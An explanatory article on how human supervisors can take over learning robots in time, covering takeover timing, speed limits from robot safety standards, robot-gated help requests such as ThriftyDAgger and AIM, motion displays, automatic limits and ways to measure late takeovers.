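Rewards can also go to the wrong actions. Teegavarapu and colleagues' own method gives a bonus for the supervisor's corrective actions, to encourage the learner to explore similar ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of an action includes the rewards that follow it, so the bonus would also raise the estimated value of the mistakes before the takeover. At the same 3% reduction per step, a bonus of 0.5 still adds about 0.37 to the value of an action ten steps earlier. The policy could therefore learn to drift off the road because a rewarded correction follows.

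To prevent this, the method estimates future value without the bonus and adds the bonus only at the corrected steps. In simulation, its success rate was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. When Teegavarapu and colleagues let the bonus spread backwards, success fell as the bonus grew.

### The case for later takeovers

In December 2025, Zhao and colleagues advised almost the opposite, leaving the robot alone the first time it goes badly off course. They argue that in some uncertain states the robot has to try different actions and see the results, even if a person helps. If the robot always gets help early, it never learns where its own actions would have led.

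Whether a late takeover is useful depends on what the algorithm does with the failure that precedes it. HG-DAgger discards the learner's driving, so the learner gains nothing from ten more seconds of drifting. Zhao and colleagues use reinforcement learning and store everything the robot does. The robot receives a reward of 10 for completing the task and loses 0.05 for each step that doesn't complete it, so a failed attempt is informative even if nobody knows when the error began. RLIF also uses reinforcement learning, but its only signal is the takeover itself, so delay affects it much more.

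The evidence on how waiting affects the policy is fairly weak. Zhao and colleagues say that the timing of takeovers strongly affected training, particularly for two existing reinforcement-learning methods, but they don't report a controlled comparison of early and late takeovers. The closest is a test with two operators, one skilled and familiar with when to intervene, the other unskilled. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, HG-DAgger reached an average success rate of 63% after an hour, but the lower end of its range was 40%. Zhao and colleagues' method held steady at about 74%. This fits the idea that imitation depends more on good takeovers, but the operators differed in how well they controlled the robot as well as in their timing.

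Another test shows how narrow an imitation policy can be. After the robot had learned to close a bin, the researchers moved the bin as the gripper approached. HG-DAgger's success rate fell from 93% to 7%, while the rate for Zhao and colleagues' method fell only from 100% to 93%. Practice at exploring may have helped their method, but it can't fully explain the result, because the two other reinforcement-learning methods dropped to 33% and 47%.

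Zhao and colleagues limit the harm from waiting by having the supervisor step in earlier on the next attempt after the learner repeats a mistake. This provides the early correction that a late takeover leaves out, and the supervisor can prepare for it because they have already seen the error twice. The rule works when the early failures are harmless, as they often are for an arm confined to a small virtual box, and when the learner repeats its mistakes.

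## Ways to make timely takeover more likely

A supervisor who is sometimes late needs more time to respond, a way to respond faster, or a robot that does less damage when nobody steps in. Most measures that provide one of these have a drawback, often that the supervisor has to watch for longer or becomes less attentive.

### Slowing the robot

Slowing the robot is the simplest way to give the supervisor more time to take over. In the earlier stopping-distance example, the arm is 22 centimetres from a glass and moving at 25 centimetres per second, which leaves the supervisor 0.8 seconds. Halving the speed leaves 1.7 seconds, slightly more than twice as long, because the arm also needs less time to brake.

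People react more slowly to slow errors because they are harder to see, which offsets some of this gain. In the pilot experiment by Helander and colleagues, cutting the arm's speed by 40%, from 25 to 15 centimetres per second, shortened the overrun by only about a fifth, or 1.5 centimetres. The supervisor still gains time overall. If a glass had stood 10 centimetres past the target, the slower arm would have taken 0.27 seconds longer to reach it, while people needed only 0.09 seconds longer to react.

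The main drawback of slowing the robot is that the supervisor has to watch for longer. At half speed, the same number of attempts takes twice as long, and the supervisor sees half as many errors per minute. Both changes make it harder to stay attentive, so a team that slows the robot may also need shorter shifts.

Slowing the robot down can also change the task. Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, for example, can't be done slowly. In one task, Teegavarapu and colleagues had a robot pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker. The beans fall equally fast however slowly the arm moves, so at quarter speed more of them leave the tube before it reaches the beaker. A learner trained at that speed would have to relearn the timing at full speed, and the supervisor would have new errors to catch.

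### The 250 mm/s limit

Industrial robots have had a standard slow speed since the 1980s, mainly to protect technicians who program or repair them at close range. The American standard of the time required every robot to have a slow speed at which no part moved faster than 25 centimetres (10 inches) per second. *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor* (Etherton, 1987) explains that this speed was supposed to give people time to recognise a hazard and react before the arm could crush them against a fixed object. But Etherton also co-wrote the paper by Helander and colleagues that called the limit arbitrary.

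Japan's limit of 14 centimetres per second has a clearer basis. It is based on the assumption that a worker's face might be 20 to 30 centimetres from the robot. At that speed, the arm covers almost 20 centimetres during a slow response, just under the shortest of these distances. At 25 centimetres per second, it would cover 35.5 centimetres and hit the worker. The higher limit may therefore protect someone who responds at a typical speed but not someone who responds slowly, and neither limit helps someone who doesn't notice the movement.

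The higher figure, 250 millimetres per second, has lasted anyway. *News About Changes in Robot Standards* describes a revision that renamed "slow speed" as "reduced speed" but kept the same value. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) is the third edition of the international standard for the robots themselves. In *Reduced-speed in collaborative mode*, a user of a robot maker's forum quotes the 2025 version of that standard's companion, which still gives this figure as the maximum for the reduced-speed function.

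DGUV's *Industrial robots*, guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, treats the figure as an upper limit and recommends slower speeds where the robot could crush or shear something. It also recommends a safe control system to monitor the speed, but notes that the standard permits robots without one if the operator has a safe enabling switch, which a person must hold for the robot to move. Such a switch could help in robot learning because letting go is quicker than reaching for a stop button, though it won't help if the supervisor keeps holding it while distracted.

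For a learning robot, 250 millimetres per second is a reasonable starting point when the main risk is to an alert person nearby. It is much too fast if the supervisor also has to protect a glass 5 centimetres from the gripper.

### Robots that request help

Robot gating turns some of the learner's silent failures into requests, so the supervisor doesn't have to discover every error alone.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses two tests to decide when the system should ask a human to take over. The novelty test, like HG-DAgger's measure of doubt, uses disagreement among several policies as a sign that the state is unfamiliar.

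A familiar state can also be difficult. A robot threading a ring over a peg may have been in the same position many times, but a small error there still ruins the attempt. The risk test is meant for these states. A network estimates the chance of success from state s after action a,

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{t'-t}\,\mathbb{1}_{\mathcal{G}}(s_{t'})\right]$$

where $\mathbb{1}_{\mathcal{G}}$ is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, and γ, slightly below 1, makes later success count for less. The attempt ends at the first success, so Q can't exceed 1, and the risk is 1 − Q. With γ at 0.99, a robot that is certain to finish in 10 steps has a risk of about 10%. If it has only an even chance of finishing then, and otherwise fails, the risk is 55%.

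The system requests a takeover when either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. The team chooses a budget, such as 1% of steps, and the software sets each threshold so that that share of the states the robot has visited exceeds it. Control returns to the learner only when its proposed action is close to the supervisor's and the risk is below the median. This stricter condition prevents control from switching back and forth.

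"Risk" here means the risk of not finishing the task. A robot that knocks over a glass on its way to a successful insertion has a low risk by this measure. A team that wants the robot to request a takeover before it causes damage would also have to train the network on examples of damage.

In a simulated version of the ring task, the finished ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. Removing either the novelty test or the risk test reduced ThriftyDAgger's successes to 49. However, the person supplied about 44 actions per successful training episode with ThriftyDAgger and 20 with HG-DAgger, so some of the advantage may come from the extra data. When a real surgical robot routed a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference too small to show which method is better.

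Hoque and colleagues also had ten people supervise three simulated robots at once. With HG-DAgger, participants only watched the robots and decided when to step in. With ThriftyDAgger, they played a memory card game until a robot requested help. The robots completed 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger.

A robot that had requested help waited until the person was free, and the robots were idle for an average of 26 steps. Waiting loses time, but a robot that can wait safely gives its supervisor almost unlimited time to respond. A car at speed can't wait safely, so it would have to ask for help several seconds before the danger, as the driving studies recommend. A test of whether the current state is unfamiliar doesn't guarantee that much warning.

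### Learning when to ask

Uncertainty is also an imperfect sign of danger. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives an example from a driving simulator in which the car in front suddenly turns right. The supervisor thinks a takeover is necessary, but an uncertainty test doesn't request one because the policies choose similar actions. On a later bend, the test requests help although the learner is driving well.

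The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) learns a score that is meant to predict when the supervisor would step in. In states where the expert has acted, training moves the score of the expert's action towards −1, and moves the score of the learner's action towards +1 if the two actions differ by more than a set amount. The system requests help when the learner's proposed action scores higher than 95% of those in its stored driving data. Training also passes high scores back to earlier states, so that a request can come before the mistake. Without this step, the finished policy's success rate fell from 82% to 57%.

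In the driving simulator, with 2,000 steps of expert involvement each, AIM reached that 82%, HG-DAgger 61% and ThriftyDAgger 58%. ThriftyDAgger therefore doesn't outperform human gating on every task.

The budget counts watching as involvement, which is fair if a team wants to save the supervisor's time. But AIM's learner drove about 5,800 further steps with no expert involved, almost ten minutes at ten steps per second. The main results describe how well the finished policy drove, not how often the car crashed during those minutes. The experts were trained networks that took control at the same step as the request, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the method with people. The experiment therefore shows that well-chosen requests can save labour, but it doesn't show that a person would respond to them in time.

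### Errors that trigger no request

A gate can make late takeovers more common if the supervisor relies on it. Let q be the share of errors that trigger a request, r the share of those that the supervisor corrects in time, and u the share of the other errors that the supervisor still corrects in time. The share of errors with a late or missed takeover is then

$$L = 1 - qr - (1-q)u$$

Suppose a supervisor corrects 90% of errors in time without any requests, so L, the share not corrected in time, is 10% under human gating. Now suppose a gate flags 80% of errors and the supervisor corrects 98% of those in time. If the supervisor watches as carefully as before, L falls to 3.6%. If they stop watching, they correct none of the unflagged errors (u = 0) and L rises to 21.6%, more than twice the rate under human gating. To match human gating without any watching, the gate would have to flag 92% of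 errors.

Neither of the two papers gives this share in its main results. The policies are also likely to agree on the errors that a novelty test misses, such as a learner's confident drift towards the edge of the road after training on late corrections. Using requests in addition to watching is probably safest, but it gives up much of the saved labour. It may also not last, because a supervisor who sees the gate work well has less reason to keep watching.

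### Showing the predicted motion

A display of where the robot is heading can give the supervisor earlier evidence of an error. Cai and colleagues built one for Predictive Preference Learning, a method they tested with people in a driving simulator. Dots on the screen show where the car will go over the next second if the learner keeps repeating its current action. They are green if the path is safe and red if it leads to a crash.

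The display updates once a second. If the car keeps moving while the supervisor looks at the dots, a crash appears on the display between zero and one second before it happens, or half a second on average. This is shorter than a typical response time, although the supervisor can also see the road and may have already noticed the danger. Refreshing the path ten times a second would give nearly the full second of notice, and this seems feasible because computing the path takes about a hundredth of a second.

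Forecasting further ahead is harder because the learner won't keep repeating the same action. Before a bend, the dots may leave the road even though the learner is about to turn. They may also show a safe path just before the learner swerves. Cai and colleagues tested a simpler forecast that treats all other traffic as stationary. Such a forecast would predict a crash for a car travelling 8 metres behind another at 10 metres per second, even if the gap stayed the same. After too many false warnings, the supervisor would probably learn to ignore the dots.

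The finished policy succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 46% for proxy value propagation, and people drove for 29% of the training steps instead of 49%. The learning algorithm also differed, so it is hard to attribute these gains to the display. Early takeovers keep the car away from danger, so the learner gets few examples of what to do there. To compensate, Cai and colleagues copy each correction to the next four predicted states and train the learner to prefer the person's action to its own in all of them. When they removed this training in runs with simulated supervisors, the success rate fell from 81% to 42%. The most direct test of whether the display helps would be a comparison with it switched off, but their main results include neither this nor response times.

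Robot arms that plan in chunks could show the supervisor their planned path instead of a guess. With the 32-action chunks that Teegavarapu and colleagues used, a display could show up to about three seconds of upcoming motion at ten actions per second. Even an accurate display of the arm's path won't warn the supervisor that a test tube is about to slip.

### Limits that act without the supervisor

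Automatic limits don't depend on human reaction time. Universal Robots' *Robot Limits*, from the manual for its robot arms, lists adjustable maximums for speed, momentum, force, power, stopping time and stopping distance. A shorter permitted stopping time lowers the arm's top speed. With steady braking at 2 m/s², for example, an arm that must stop within 300 milliseconds can't move faster than 0.6 metres per second.

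A stopping limit covers only what happens after the stop signal. At 0.6 metres per second, the arm stops within 9 centimetres of receiving the signal, but it travels another 48 centimetres before that if the supervisor takes 0.8 seconds to respond. A team that relies on a person to press the button has to add the two distances.

Learning experiments commonly limit the robot's position. Teegavarapu and colleagues restricted their single-arm robot to a virtual safety box while it learned to drop a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. This box, like the one Zhao and colleagues used, limits where the gripper goes but not what it does there, so the robot could still tear off a button. A force limit might help with the button, but inserting a peg may take a push firm enough to damage the shirt. The right limit therefore depends on the task and sometimes on its stage.

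A safety filter is more flexible because it checks each command before the robot carries it out. It could block any command that would leave the arm unable to stop before an obstacle. At 25 centimetres per second, with one check every tenth of a second, the arm would need about 4 centimetres of clearance, compared with 22 centimetres if it relied on a person who takes 0.8 seconds to react. The emergency braking that Uber had switched off in its test cars also acts without waiting for a person.

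A filter can protect an object, such as a glass, only if it can locate the object and has a rule for protecting it. A learned filter can also fail to block some harmful actions. In Road Runner, the learner found a way to die that the Blocker didn't prevent. Automatic limits therefore work best against collisions and excessive force. The supervisor still has to catch errors that depend on the purpose of the task, such as assembling parts in the wrong order.

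### Breaks, rotation and a second supervisor

Work schedules mainly affect how often the supervisor notices an error. The best evidence comes from the vigilance experiments, where both short interruptions and long rests helped. Stopping for 30 seconds every five minutes would take up 9% of a session, while alternating half-hour watches with half-hour rests would require twice as many people for the same hours of training.

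A break after an hour is probably too late, since much of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes. Breaks also don't address complacency. The operator in Tempe wasn't fatigued, and a rested person can still decide that the car doesn't need watching. In robot learning, rotating supervisors makes errors harder to anticipate, because the new supervisor doesn't know the learner's current habits. Watching a few recent failures before starting a shift might help.

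A second supervisor could greatly reduce slow responses if the two people's lapses were independent. With the illustrative response times used earlier, one person takes longer than 2 seconds about 8% of the time, and both would do so only 0.7% of the time. But their lapses won't be fully independent. If 3 of those 8 percentage points came from errors that are hard for anyone to see on the screen, both people would be slow a little over 3% of the time. Each person may also leave the response to the other, so the team should decide in advance who does what. One sensible division is for the main supervisor to make corrections while the second person only watches for danger and presses stop, which saves the time needed to choose a correction.

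### How a team could measure its own lateness

Any of these measures may fail for a particular robot and supervisor, so a team should time its own takeovers. For each error, the team needs five timestamps from the same clock.

| Time to record | Possible source |
|---|---|
| First visible sign of the error | Video of the supervisor's view |
| Supervisor's first input | Controller log |
| First change in the robot's motion | Joint sensors |
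| Last moment when an input could prevent harm | Simulation or the stopping-distance formula |
| Harm, if any | Contact sensors or video |

The start of the error is the hardest to identify. Two people can mark it separately on the video, without seeing when the supervisor reacted, and the team can report how far apart their marks are. When the team inserts an error deliberately, it knows when the robot received the faulty command and only has to find when the result became visible to the supervisor.

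Robot-safety researchers have used inserted errors for decades. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* describes a test in which nine young men had to stop an industrial arm when it moved past its expected stopping point. The researchers measured how far the arm overran and how often people failed to respond. A robot-learning team could run a similar test with a padded gripper and a foam copy of the glass. The team should keep the inserted errors out of the training data, or at least label them, so that the learner doesn't imitate them.

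The errors should come at unpredictable times and about as often as real ones. Helander and colleagues inserted three in every 20 to 30 movements, which might suit a robot early in its learning but would keep the supervisor of a skilled robot unusually alert. At a more realistic rate of one in 100 movements, with 10 seconds per movement, collecting 40 errors takes about 11 hours. A team without that much time could insert errors more often and treat the results as optimistic. The extra errors may be worth keeping during ordinary training, since people detect a larger share of errors when errors are common.

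The results should include every error, whether or not anyone responded. If the supervisor corrects 35 of 40 errors in time, corrects 2 late and never notices 3, the late or missed share is 5 in 40, or 12.5%. Leaving out the unnoticed errors lowers it to 2 in 37, or about 5%. The team should also report results separately for stalls and errors that would cause a collision, for subtle and obvious errors, and for the start and end of a session.

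Ordinary training runs are usually too short to show how rare late takeovers are. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded 17 takeovers in a run with their own method on one of the two-armed tasks. If none of 17 takeovers were late, the true share of late takeovers could still be as high as 16%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Reporting the margin for each error, the available time minus the response time, makes better use of so little data. A team whose margins are mostly 2 seconds is in a much better position than one whose margins are mostly 0.2 seconds, even if neither has had a late takeover.

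Margins also help a team decide whether it can speed up the robot. Suppose the supervisor takes 1.2 seconds to respond when the arm is 22 centimetres from the glass and moving at 12.5 centimetres per second. The available time is 1.7 seconds, so the margin is about half a second. At 25 centimetres per second, the same response would be almost 0.4 seconds too late. People may react somewhat faster to a faster arm, so the team should repeat the test with the foam glass at the higher speed before using a real one.
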